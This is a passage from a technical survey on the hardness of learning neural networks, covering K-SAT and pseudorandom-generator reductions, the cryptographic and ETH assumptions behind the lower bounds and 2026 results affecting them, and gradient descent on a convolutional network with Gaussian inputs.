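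To refute random formulas, an algorithm must report "unsatisfiable" for almost all of them but never for a satisfiable formula. Refutation gets easier as the number of clauses grows and, as far as anyone knows, harder as the clauses get longer. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz assume that for every d there is a clause length K for which no polynomial-time algorithm can refute random formulas with nᵈ clauses.

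To turn a formula into training data, we treat each clause as an input. A satisfying assignment acts as the unknown function, which labels a clause 1 if the assignment satisfies it. The data also need examples labelled 0, because every clause in the formula is labelled 1 and a learner could otherwise succeed by always answering 1.

Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz therefore combine clauses into groups of q that share no variables, and they label a group 1 if the assignment satisfies all its clauses. They then replace about half of the groups with freshly drawn random groups labelled 0. These labels are correct if the assignment violates at least one clause in each new group. It satisfies all q clauses of a random group with probability

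(1 − 2⁻ᴷ)^q.

With K = 3 and q = 20 this is about 7%, so a million new groups would contain about 69,000 wrong labels. With q = 200, the chance of any wrong label among a million groups is about 1 in 400,000. For a fixed K and a polynomial number of groups, a sufficiently large multiple of log n is enough for q.

If the original formula was random, the groups labelled 1 and those labelled 0 have the same distribution, so the labels are coin flips. If it was satisfiable, a threshold network with q hidden units can compute all the labels. For each position in a group and each variable or negated variable, one input bit indicates whether that entry occupies that position. Hidden unit r gives weight 1 to the bits for entries in clause r that are true under the satisfying assignment, and 0 to the rest, so its weighted sum is the number of true entries in the clause. For instance, if X₁ is true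 and X₂ and X₃ are false, the clause "X₁ or X₂ or not X₃" gives a sum of 2. The unit outputs 1 if the sum exceeds ½, and the output unit computes the AND of all q hidden units.

An efficient learner for such networks could tell the two cases apart and would therefore refute random formulas. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz conclude that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn whenever their number grows faster than log n, for example as (log n)^1.1.

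Even predicting slightly better than chance is hard. Boosting combines many weak predictors into an accurate one by training a weak learner repeatedly on reweighted versions of the data. A distribution-free weak learner must work on all these versions. If its error were always at most ½ − 1/nᶜ for some constant c, boosting would turn it into an accurate learner, which the assumption rules out.

### Any growing number of hidden units

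The factor log n comes from the need to produce negative examples, and other kinds of constraint avoid it. *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* uses constraints on K variables that very few assignments satisfy. Negating suitable variables in such a constraint gives a new constraint, which any assignment satisfying the original violates. Altering every second constraint this way produces correct negative examples without large groups. The labels then come from an OR of at most 2ᴷ ANDs, which is the negation of an intersection of at most 2ᴷ halfspaces, a constant number when K is fixed.

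It follows that a class is hard to learn if its number of hidden units grows without limit, however slowly. For any learner that uses at most nᵈ bits, there is a fixed clause length K, depending on d, such that the learner must fail on networks with 2ᴷ hidden units. If the number of permitted hidden units grows like log log n, it eventually exceeds 2ᴷ, so the learner fails on the class for large enough n. Another learner may need a different K, which the proof allows because the hard distribution may depend on the learner. In cryptography, by contrast, a single distribution has to defeat every attacker.

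The assumption behind this result covered many kinds of constraint that nobody had studied, and Allen, O'Donnell and Witmer refuted it about a year later, as *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) recounts. But the method remained usable, and Daniely and Vardi recovered the result from a different assumption in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021).

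A local pseudorandom generator stretches a seed of n random bits into nˢ bits, with s > 1. Each output bit is a fixed function P of k seed bits, where k is a constant and the positions of those bits are public. The assumption is that for every s, some such generator produces bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell from coin flips. Telling them apart is almost exactly the problem that the learning argument needs. Each set of k positions is an input, the corresponding output bit is its label, and the seed is the unknown function. P produces both labels, so the argument needs no extra step to create negative examples. Since P depends on only k bits, an OR of at most 2ᵏ ANDs can compute it.

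Under a stronger assumption about one particular P, Daniely and Vardi also showed that learning an intersection of k halfspaces, for fixed k, takes time at least n^(βk) for some constant β > 0. A conjecture by Applebaum and Shachar Lovett would allow β = 1/11, in which case learning an intersection of 110 halfspaces would take time at least about n¹⁰. A polynomial-time learner could still exist for each fixed k, but the degree of the polynomial would have to grow with k.

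*Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2024) proves a similar limit for statistical query algorithms without unproved assumptions. To learn an intersection of k halfspaces, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages accurate to within n^(−ck), for some constant c > 0.

### From halfspaces to ReLU networks

These lower bounds apply directly to two-layer threshold networks, and they extend to ReLU networks by replacing the threshold units with pairs of ReLUs. Livni and colleagues showed that the hardness persists even when the weights are limited and the network's output is never close to the decision boundary.

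Suppose that all inputs and weights are whole numbers. For each halfspace r, we can then choose a weighted sum z_r that is at least 1 inside the halfspace and at most 0 outside it. The network

f(x) = 2·Σ_r [max(0, z_r) − max(0, z_r − 1)] − 2k + 1

outputs 1 if x lies in all k halfspaces. Each halfspace that does not contain x lowers the output by 2, so otherwise f(x) is at most −1. The sign of f therefore gives the label, and f always stays at least 1 away from 0. (The formula printed in Livni and colleagues' appendix outputs 0 when x lies in all the halfspaces and so lacks this margin. The version above restores it.)

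Livni and colleagues limit the weights by requiring that, for each unit, the absolute values of the incoming weights and the threshold add up to at most L. Learning remains hard if L is proportional to the number of inputs. The networks built from K-SAT formulas easily stay within this limit, because each hidden unit gives weight 1 to only a small share of the inputs and weight 0 to the rest. At the output unit, the weights and the constant add up to 6k − 1.

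Steep enough sigmoids can also replace the threshold units. For example, if the weighted sums of 100 halfspaces are always at least ½ away from the boundary, we can multiply all the weights by 12. The 100 sigmoids then add up to at least 99.75 if x lies in all the halfspaces, and at most 99.003 if it lies outside at least one, so an output threshold of 99.5 separates the two cases.

Sigmoids this steep need large weights. If L is a constant, Livni and colleagues prove that two-layer sigmoid networks with a margin can be learned in polynomial time. A polynomial of limited degree then approximates the network closely enough, and we can learn the polynomial as a single threshold unit whose inputs are products of the original inputs. The degree rises quickly with L. For L = 3 and n inputs, the bound on the running time is polynomial in n⁵⁵/ε, which is too large to be useful in practice.

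All of these networks apply a threshold to their final output. Daniely and Vardi's 2021 result covers networks without that threshold, which output a weighted sum of ReLUs, with squared loss and any growing number of hidden units.

These theorems also apply to over-parameterised students. An improper learner may return a student with n³ hidden units, trained by any polynomial-time method. If the assumptions hold, such a student must therefore fail for some input distributions and some small teachers. This is compatible with the experiment in which larger students trained faster, because that experiment used random inputs and a random teacher.

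### Teachers with random weights

In the constructions so far, the teacher's weights encode a secret key, a seed or a satisfying assignment. Real networks may have less contrived weights, and perhaps typical weights make learning easy. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, tested this possibility with teachers whose first-layer weights are random. Each teacher takes n inputs, sums the outputs of about (log n)² hidden ReLUs, and clips the sum to [0, 1].

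The learner has an easier task than in the standard model because it has to succeed only for most weights. The teacher's weights are drawn at random, and an adversary who knows them then chooses the input distribution. With probability at least ¾, the learner must return a predictor whose average squared error is at most 1/10. Daniely and Vardi prove that no polynomial-time learner can do this, under the same assumption about random K-SAT formulas as before. The theorem holds if the weights are independent and each is normally distributed, uniform on an interval, or equal to r or −r with equal probability. It also holds if each hidden unit's weight vector is uniform on a sphere or follows a general multivariate normal distribution.

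The proof starts with contrived weights and disguises them as random ones. Consider a single hidden unit whose unknown weights wᵢ are all 1 or −1. For each input coordinate, we draw a standard normal number zᵢ and replace xᵢ with xᵢ/zᵢ. The labels do not change, because

Σᵢ (zᵢwᵢ)·(xᵢ/zᵢ) = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ.

The new data therefore come from a unit with weights zᵢwᵢ. Since the normal distribution is symmetric, zᵢwᵢ is a standard normal number whether wᵢ is 1 or −1. We have turned the hidden weights into random ones without knowing them. For example, let w = (1, −1, 1) and z = (0.5, −1.2, 2). The new weights are (0.5, 1.2, 2), and the input (1, 1, 0) becomes (2, −0.83, 0). The weighted sum is 0 both before and after the change.

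Daniely and Vardi first show that learning a network is hard even if each hidden unit receives a separate block of inputs and all units have the same pattern of weights 1 and −1. They then mix the blocks with a random matrix, so that each hidden unit has independent random weights on all the inputs. They prove that this matrix is almost always invertible and does not make the input vectors too long, so a learner that worked for most random networks could also learn the block-structured ones. Their theorem holds for every polynomial-time learner. An earlier theorem by Ohad Shamir covered only algorithms whose results are unaffected by linear transformations of the inputs, which excludes standard gradient descent.

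The theorem rules out many possible explanations for successful training, because no typical property of these random weights is enough to guarantee efficient distribution-free learning. A property counts as typical here if random weights have it with probability at least 0.9. One example could be that no two hidden units have nearly parallel weight vectors. If an efficient learner succeeded with probability 0.9 on every teacher with a given typical property and every input distribution, it would succeed on random teachers with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which the theorem excludes. A property that random weights rarely have might still be enough.

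The same holds for simple convolutional networks, in which all hidden units apply the same random weights to separate patches of the input. For a version with more hidden units and weights scaled as in the common Xavier initialisation, the hard inputs have length at most √n. A standard Gaussian input is typically about that long, so the hardness does not depend on unusually large inputs. However, the input distribution must be allowed to vary with the teacher. The disguise divides each input coordinate by the random number that multiplies the corresponding weight, so the inputs carry information about the weights. The theorem therefore does not rule out guarantees that assume random weights and inputs chosen independently of them.

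## The unproved assumptions behind the lower bounds

The theorem about random weights assumes that random K-SAT formulas are hard to refute. Every other lower bound so far that covers all algorithms also depends on an unproved conjecture. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, Pitt and Valiant showed in 1988 that if RP = NP, almost every class that theorists study can be learned fast. An unconditional lower bound for such a class would therefore prove RP ≠ NP. Lower bounds for restricted methods, such as statistical query algorithms, can be proved without such a conjecture.

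P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although AI systems had settled many other famous problems that autumn. Complexity theorists disagreed about how close an answer was. Lance Fortnow wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the problem needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. Three weeks later, Scott Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close.

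### What each assumption states

In the table, "fast" means polynomial time.

| Assumption | Statement | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | Some problems with quickly checkable solutions have no fast algorithm | Hardness of fitting three threshold units or two ReLUs |
| RP ≠ NP | The same, even for randomised algorithms | Hardness of proper learning |
| Security of RSA | Without the prime factors of N, no fast algorithm finds cube roots modulo N, even for a small share of inputs | Improper hardness of threshold networks with a fixed number of layers |
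| Hardness of lattice problems | No fast algorithm finds the shortest vector of every lattice, even if that vector is much shorter than all others except its multiples | Improper hardness of intersections of n^ε halfspaces |
| Hardness of refuting random K-SAT | For every d there is a clause length K for which no fast algorithm can refute random formulas with nᵈ clauses | Improper hardness of intersections of slightly more than log n halfspaces, and of teachers with random weights |
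| Local pseudorandom generators | For every s, some generator stretches n random bits to nˢ bits that look random to every fast algorithm, and each output bit depends on a constant number of seed bits | Improper hardness of two-layer networks with any growing number of hidden units |
| Learning with Rounding | Rounded sums that involve a secret list of numbers look random to every fast algorithm | Improper hardness of networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs |

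Learning with Rounding is a variant of Regev's problem Learning with Errors (LWE). In LWE, the secret is a list of whole numbers s₁, …, sₙ. Each example has an input of random whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and a label, which is the remainder when s₁a₁ + … + sₙaₙ is divided by q, plus a small random error. With q = 20, the secret (3, 7) and the input (5, 4), the sum is 43 and the remainder is 3, but the label might be 2 or 4. Because these labels are noisy, LWE is best suited to lower bounds for agnostic learning. Learning with Rounding replaces the random error with a fixed rule that discards part of the remainder. With q = 20, the label could be 0 for remainders from 0 to 9 and 1 for remainders from 10 to 19. The same input always gets the same label, so the data are realisable for any class of networks that can compute the rule.

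Each of the last five assumptions implies P ≠ NP, because an algorithm that solved all NP problems quickly could find the prime factors, the lattice vector, the satisfying assignment, the seed or the secret list. Nobody knows whether the converse holds. P ≠ NP only requires that some instances are hard, whereas decryption must be hard for almost every random key. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) mentions Heuristica, Russell Impagliazzo's name for a conceivable world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In that world, fitting three threshold units would still take more than polynomial time, but all five assumptions would be false and no known argument would exclude a fast improper learner.

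The lattice assumption comes closest to bridging this gap. It says that a lattice problem is hard in the worst case, and Regev proved that breaking his cryptosystems for random keys would solve that problem for every lattice. But the problem is probably not NP-hard. If it were, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short, easily checked proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

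### Attempts to use NP-hardness against improper learners

A reduction that derives the hardness of improper learning from P ≠ NP would have to turn each logical formula into a source of labelled examples. A small network must be able to produce the labels if the formula is satisfiable, while no fast predictor of any kind can do well on them if it is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would therefore have to yield data that are unpredictable on average, so the reduction would have to derive average-case hardness from worst-case hardness.

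The obstacle that Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found in 2008 applies to two standard kinds of reduction. One kind turns each formula into a single learning problem. The other, a non-adaptive reduction, may use several learning problems but must fix them all in advance. The obstacle does not apply to reductions that choose each new problem after seeing what the learner returned for the previous ones.

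*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* avoids the obstacle by limiting the number of examples. Its class contains one function for each formula φ. Each input consists of a formula and a position i. If the formula in the input is φ, the function returns bit i of an encoded satisfying assignment of φ, and otherwise it returns 0. The encoding is an error-correcting code, so anyone who knows most of the bits can work out the rest.

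If φ has n variables, a learner can quickly recover the assignment from a number of informative examples proportional to n. A learner with unlimited time needs only one, because the example contains φ and the learner can solve it.

Suppose a polynomial-time learner needed only ten examples. To solve a formula φ, we could choose ten positions at random and try all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 labellings. For the correct labelling, the learner would probably return a predictor that gets most of the encoded bits right. We could then decode the assignment and check it. This would solve an NP-complete problem in randomised polynomial time. The same argument works for any number of examples proportional to log n, because the number of labellings is then polynomial in n. So unless RP = NP, no polynomial-time learner can succeed with so few examples, whatever kind of predictor it returns.

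This reduction is non-adaptive, but it avoids the 2008 obstacle because it applies only to learners that use few examples. With 1,000 examples there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings to try, and the argument would fail. It has to fail once there are enough examples, since the class is then easy to learn. The lower bounds for improper learning of networks are stronger because they hold for any polynomial number of examples. No one has yet derived such a bound for networks from P ≠ NP or RP ≠ NP.

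Cavalar and colleagues accept a different restriction. They study learning monotone formulas, which combine input bits using AND and OR without negation, and require the learner to return a monotone circuit. The circuit can reuse intermediate results and may be far larger than the target formula. This restriction helps because mathematicians can prove, without any assumption, that certain functions need very large monotone circuits. The reduction can therefore turn an unsatisfiable formula into data that no small monotone circuit predicts. Cavalar and colleagues conclude that learning monotone formulas of size n takes time at least n to a power proportional to log n. They note that removing the restriction on the output would be at least as difficult as proving that learning general circuits is NP-hard.

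The July 2026 theorem assumes the randomised Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is that even randomised algorithms need exponential time to solve 3SAT. OpenAI refuted this hypothesis three months later.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the original hypothesis in 1999. It states that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI's algorithm takes time

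2^O(n·log log n/√log n),

apart from a factor polynomial in the length of the formula, as Computational Complexity reports. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so no constant c is small enough. The algorithm also handles longer clauses of any fixed length and counts all the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found another such algorithm independently, which Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes.

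NP-hardness results are unaffected because this running time is still far from polynomial. If we set the hidden constant to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 967,000 instead of 1,000,000. A running time of n¹⁰ would be only about 2¹⁹⁹. In practice there is no gain at this size, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

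The new algorithm does not make training faster either. *Computational Complexity* points out that it does not help with problems such as the travelling salesman problem, because writing them as 3SAT formulas takes too many variables. Network fitting has the same difficulty, since the formula needs extra variables for the arithmetic on every example.

But theorems that used the hypothesis, or a stronger version of it, to derive a specific running time now rest on a false premise. The stronger versions include the randomised hypothesis, Gap-ETH and the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. Gap-ETH states that it takes exponential time even to tell satisfiable 3SAT formulas from formulas in which every assignment violates at least some fixed fraction of the clauses. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis states that for long enough clauses, no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.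 All three are false because each implies the original hypothesis.

Goel and colleagues assumed Gap-ETH, the stronger form of the hypothesis, in their running-time bound for realisable data. For ReLU networks with d inputs and n examples, exhaustive methods take time n to a power proportional to d. In 2022, Vincent Froese, Christoph Hertrich and Rolf Niedermeier used the original hypothesis to show that these methods are essentially optimal. Their W[1]-hardness result needs only a weaker conjecture, which the refutation does not contradict.

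The reductions in these papers are still correct, so a weaker conjecture about 3SAT would give weaker bounds. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests one: for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(nᶜ). The theorem about monotone formulas shows how much such a replacement could save. Apart from constants, its reduction turns a 3SAT formula with n variables into a learning problem with N = 2^√n inputs. Since log₂ N = √n, we have

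2ⁿ = N^(log₂ N),

which explains the form of the original bound. If 3SAT takes time 2^(nᶜ) even for randomised algorithms, the same calculation gives

2^(nᶜ) = N^((log₂ N)^(2c − 1)).

For c = 0.9, the exponent is (log₂ N)^0.8, which grows with N, so learning with monotone circuits of polynomial size would remain hard. For c = ½ or less, the exponent no longer grows, and the reduction does not imply hardness. Gasarch's conjecture does not specify how large c is.

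*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* is less affected, because its result for log n examples needs only RP ≠ NP. Its sharpest theorem can no longer rely on its premise, the randomised hypothesis. That theorem showed that learning takes exponential time with fewer than δn examples, for some constant δ > 0, although learning is fast with some larger constant multiple of n. For any c > 0, if 3SAT takes time 2^(nᶜ) even for randomised algorithms, the argument still rules out fast learning from fewer than about nᶜ examples.

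### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of another conjecture about NP, which Subhash Khot made in 2002. It concerns puzzles in which each constraint links two variables, and the value of either one determines the value of the other. Khot conjectured that if the variables have enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles in which almost all constraints can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. Aaronson explains in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the conjecture makes many optimisation problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method does.

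At least one learning result depended on the conjecture. In 2011 Ilias Diakonikolas, Ryan O'Donnell, Rocco Servedio and Yi Wu studied threshold units that receive all products of up to d inputs, for any constant d. Assuming the conjecture, they proved that even when some such unit classifies 99% of the examples correctly, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one that classifies 51% correctly. The theorem has since been proved assuming only P ≠ NP. But it concerns data with some wrong labels, and the lower bounds for realisable data never used the conjecture.

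### Recent attacks on the cryptographic and average-case assumptions

Cryptographers want to know whether an attack is feasible for the key sizes in use. For a lower bound on learning, only the growth of the running time matters, so an algorithm too slow to use in practice can still refute the assumption behind the bound. For example, a subexponential-time algorithm for 3SAT would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis even if it were impractical.

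In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI laboratory had found a fast way to factor large numbers, which would break RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that claims of a break were false. According to *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026), new Google papers on factoring only removed the unproven assumptions from the running-time analysis of the existing Number Field Sieve. The sieve's running time grows faster than any polynomial. The RSA assumption therefore still stands for ordinary computers, but not for quantum computers, which could factor quickly with Shor's algorithm if they were large enough.

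On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic properties. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that these properties make encryption more efficient, and that the best practical attacks had made essentially no use of them. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the new algorithm takes time n^O(log n) for lattices made of a fixed number of structured parts of size n. For n = 1,000, n^(log₂ n) is about 10³⁰, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰¹. Even so, an attack on the smallest keys in the current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations.

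Klivans and Sherstov's assumption concerns all lattices, so an algorithm for some structured ones does not refute it. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on the main cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on those that use structured or unstructured lattices. Other results in the same release strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) likewise describes LWE without extra structure as "apparently still standing". Learning with Rounding is at least as hard as LWE for suitable choices of the modulus and the rounding, so this evidence supports it too.

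The 3SAT algorithm applies more directly to random K-SAT and local generators. It can refute random formulas. It can also attack a local generator, because an output bit that depends on k seed bits can be written as at most 2ᵏ clauses of length k, and an assignment that satisfies all these clauses is a possible seed. Both attacks take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so they do not contradict the assumptions in the table. The standard polynomial-time methods for refuting random K-SAT need about n^(K/2) clauses, so the assumption for n³ clauses is consistent with these methods if K is at least 7.

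How much confidence these assumptions deserve is partly a matter of judgement. Gasarch compares the evidence for P ≠ NP with the evidence for the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In both cases, many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms. But a polynomial-time algorithm for 3SAT would also give one for every other problem in NP, and Gasarch finds this a more convincing reason than the failed attempts to doubt that one exists. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had no comparable support. By this standard, the assumptions about random K-SAT and local generators are weaker foundations than P ≠ NP, because the main evidence for them is that attacks have failed. The lattice assumption has somewhat more support because of Regev's proof.

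Any one of the lattice, K-SAT and generator assumptions is enough to rule out a polynomial-time learner for all two-layer threshold networks of polynomial size. The stronger claim that learning is hard for any growing number of hidden units has less support, because its proof needs local generators.

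## A network that is hard in general and learnable on Gaussian inputs

Most of the lower bounds so far allow any input distribution, and their proofs use this freedom to hide a puzzle or a secret in the inputs. We can test how much the hardness depends on the inputs by keeping the network and the realisable labels and changing only the distribution. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017) did this for a simple convolutional network in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*. They proved that fitting the network is NP-hard in general, but that gradient descent learns it in polynomial time on Gaussian inputs.

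### One filter for every part of the input

The network cuts its input x into k parts x[1], …, x[k] of equal length that do not overlap. Every hidden unit uses the same list of weights w, the filter, but reads a different part. The output is the average of the k ReLUs:

f(x) = (1/k)·[max(0, w·x[1]) + … + max(0, w·x[k])].

With k = 2 and the filter (1, −1), the input (3, 1, 0, 2) splits into (3, 1) and (0, 2). The weighted sums are 2 and −2, so the output is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Convolutional networks for images also apply the same weights to each part of the input, although the parts usually overlap.

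The earlier NP-hardness proofs do not cover this network because they are for networks in which each hidden unit can have its own weights. Brutzkus and Globerson therefore give a new reduction from Set-Splitting with k parts, which they show remains NP-complete when there are d elements and at most (k − 1)d subsets.

As in Goel and colleagues' reduction for separate ReLUs, each hidden unit stands for one part of the split. The units share a filter, so the construction gives them different roles by dividing the filter into k pieces of d weights each, where d is the number of elements in the puzzle. A vector v of d zeros and ones describes an element or a subset. Part i of the input contains v in its i-th block and zeros everywhere else, so hidden unit i uses only the i-th piece of the filter. The label is 1/k if v describes a single element and 0 if it describes a subset.

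The earlier example has elements 1, 2, 3 and subsets {1,2} and {2,3}, with k = 2. The parts {2} and {1,3} split both subsets. Each piece of the filter has weight 1 for the elements of its part and −d = −3 for the others, so the pieces are (−3, 1, −3) and (1, −3, 1).

| v | Describes | Label | First weighted sum | Second weighted sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | element 1 | ½ | −3 | 1 | ½ |
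| 010 | element 2 | ½ | 1 | −3 | ½ |
| 001 | element 3 | ½ | −3 | 1 | ½ |
| 110 | {1,2} | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 011 | {2,3} | 0 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The fit is perfect. If we add the subset {1,3}, the sums for 101 are −6 and 2, so the output is 1 instead of 0. No other filter can fit all six examples either, because these three subsets have no split.

An approximate fit also gives a split. Suppose the average squared error is below 1/(4k⁵d), which is 1/384 in the example. There are at most kd training examples, so the squared error on each is below 1/(4k⁴), and the output is within 1/(2k²) of the label, or ⅛ for k = 2. The output on each element is then above ⅜, so at least one of the two weighted sums exceeds ¼. We assign the element to the part corresponding to such a unit. The two elements of a subset cannot both be in the same part, because that unit's weighted sum for the subset would then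 exceed ½ and the network's output would exceed ¼, but the output has to be below ⅛.

It is therefore NP-hard to find a filter with an error below 1/(4k⁵d), even when a perfect filter exists. For k = 10 and d = 100, this threshold is one in 40 million, while a filter of zeros already has an error of at most 1/k² = 0.01. So the theorem rules out fast algorithms that can reach any desired accuracy, but not fast algorithms that only reach a moderate error.

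### The loss on Gaussian inputs

Now suppose that the inputs are Gaussian and that a teacher with filter w\* produces the labels. Expanding the squared loss leaves averages of products of two ReLUs. Youngmin Cho and Lawrence Saul had found a formula for these: if the vectors u and v have lengths |u| and |v| and form an angle θ (in radians), then

E[max(0, u·x)·max(0, v·x)] = |u|·|v|·q(θ)/(2π), where q(θ) = sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ.

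The function q is π when the vectors point the same way, falls to 1 when they are at a right angle, and reaches 0 when they point in opposite directions.

Let w\* have length 1, and let the student's filter have length r and form the angle θ with w\*. Two hidden units that read different parts have their non-zero weights in different positions, so their weight vectors are at right angles and q = 1. Units that read the same part contribute q(θ) if one belongs to the student and the other to the teacher. Adding up the k pairs with the same part and the k(k − 1) pairs with different parts, and dividing by k², gives

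L = (1/k)·[(r² + 1)/2 − r·q(θ)/π] + ((k − 1)/(2πk))·(r − 1)².

The loss depends only on r and θ, however many weights the filter has. For k = 2 and r = 1, the loss is 0.5 at θ = 180°, 0.34 at 90°, 0.12 at 45° and 0 at 0°.

The derivative of q is −(π − θ)·sin θ, which is negative for every angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees. Turning the filter towards the teacher's therefore always lowers the loss, and the gradient can vanish only if the two filters point in the same or opposite directions. In the same direction, the loss is a multiple of (r − 1)², so the gradient vanishes only at w\*. In the opposite direction, it vanishes only at length (k − 1)/(k − 1 + π), or about 0.24 for k = 2. This is a saddle point, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The loss is very flat there, because q is only about φ³/3 at a small angle φ from the opposite direction. The loss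 also has a kink at w = 0, which is a local maximum for k ≥ 2.

A step of gradient descent with step size λ replaces w with

(1 + λc₁)·w + λc₂·w\*, where c₁ ≥ −1 and c₂ = (π − θ)/(πk).

If λ is below 1, the first factor is positive. The step then adds a positive multiple of the teacher's filter to a positive multiple of the student's, so the angle between the two filters shrinks at every step unless it is 180 degrees. For example, suppose k = 2, w\* = (1, 0), w = (0, 1) and λ = 0.5. Then c₂ = 0.25 and c₁ is about −0.34, so the new filter is (0.125, 0.83). The angle drops from 90 to 81 degrees and the loss from 0.34 to 0.26.

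Brutzkus and Globerson also show that the filter never becomes too short during gradient descent. They conclude that gradient descent from a random starting point of length 1 reaches a loss of order ε in about 1/ε² steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the step size is suitable and ε is small enough compared with δ. On Gaussian inputs, gradient descent therefore reaches in polynomial time an accuracy that is NP-hard to reach in general. Their proof uses the exact average loss, as if the training set were infinite.

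The Gaussian distribution helps because it is the same in every direction. Rotating all parts of the input in the same way leaves the distribution unchanged but can turn the teacher's filter to point anywhere. No direction is therefore harder to learn than another, so a hard problem cannot be encoded in the choice of filter. This argument applies only to a network with a single filter. If the hidden units have different weights, rotations do not change the angles between them, and some arrangements might be harder to learn than others.

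On Gaussian inputs, we could also find the filter without gradient descent. The average of max(0, w\*·x)·x over Gaussian x is w\*/2, and the other parts of the input are independent of x[1], so their terms average to zero. The average of the label times x[1] is therefore w\*/(2k), and multiplying it by 2k gives the filter. On the training set of the reduction, the same average is useless because the subsets have label 0 and contribute nothing, while the elements together contribute the same amount at every position, whatever the split. So the theorem matters mainly for what it proves about gradient descent, since simpler methods can also learn this network on Gaussian inputs.

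### The experiment

Brutzkus and Globerson compared the two cases with the same teacher. They took a set of 40 elements and 760 subsets of 20 elements each, chosen so that a valid split into two parts existed, and turned them into 800 training examples. They also used the filter for this split to label 800 Gaussian inputs. They trained on both datasets from random starting points with AdaGrad, using the best learning-rate schedule they found for each. AdaGrad is a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

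On the Gaussian inputs, training recovered the teacher's filter. On the puzzle inputs, it got stuck at a loss of 0.06, compared with about 0.1 for a filter of zeros. (These seem to be root-mean-square errors. Only 40 of the 800 labels are ½ and the rest are 0, so a filter of zeros has an average squared error of 0.0125, whose square root is 0.11.)

Both sets have the same size and use the same network, which can fit either set perfectly, so the difference must come from the inputs. But the experiment does not show that the puzzle was hard. If we assign each of the 40 elements to one of two parts by a coin flip, a given subset of 20 elements ends up in a single part with probability 2⁻¹⁹. The chance that this happens to any of the 760 subsets is at most 0.15%. A random assignment therefore almost certainly solves the puzzle, and the recipe from the worked example turns it into a perfect filter,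 which AdaGrad failed to find.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

Polynomial-time algorithms for realisable data with well-behaved inputs predate this example. In 1990, two years after Blum and Rivest's theorem, Eric Baum published one for an AND of two threshold units whose boundaries pass through the origin. It works for every distribution in which x and −x are equally likely. Proofs about gradient descent came much later, and the first ones relied on exact formulas for Gaussian inputs, like the one for q.

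Du, Lee and Tian (2017), in *When Is a Convolutional Filter Easy to Learn?*, avoided these formulas. Their argument is simplest for a single ReLU with realisable labels. An input affects the gradient only if the student's weighted sum w·x is positive. If the teacher's sum is positive as well, the error is (w − w\*)·x, and the input's contribution to the gradient, measured along w − w\*, is the square of this error. If only the student's sum is positive, the contribution is

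(w·x)·((w − w\*)·x),

which is also positive because w·x > 0 and w\*·x ≤ 0. Both contributions push the student towards the teacher, so every sufficiently small step reduces the distance between w and w\*. The input distribution affects only the speed. Training is fast if the inputs that activate both units spread evenly over all directions, and slow if they are rare or nearly absent in some direction.

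When several hidden units apply the same filter to different, possibly overlapping parts of the input, one part may activate both student and teacher while another activates only one of them. The error on one part then disturbs the gradient from another. Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent still finds the filter if this disturbance is small enough and the starting point is closer to w\* than the origin is. A random start in a small ball around the origin meets the second condition with probability above ¼, so a few restarts are enough.

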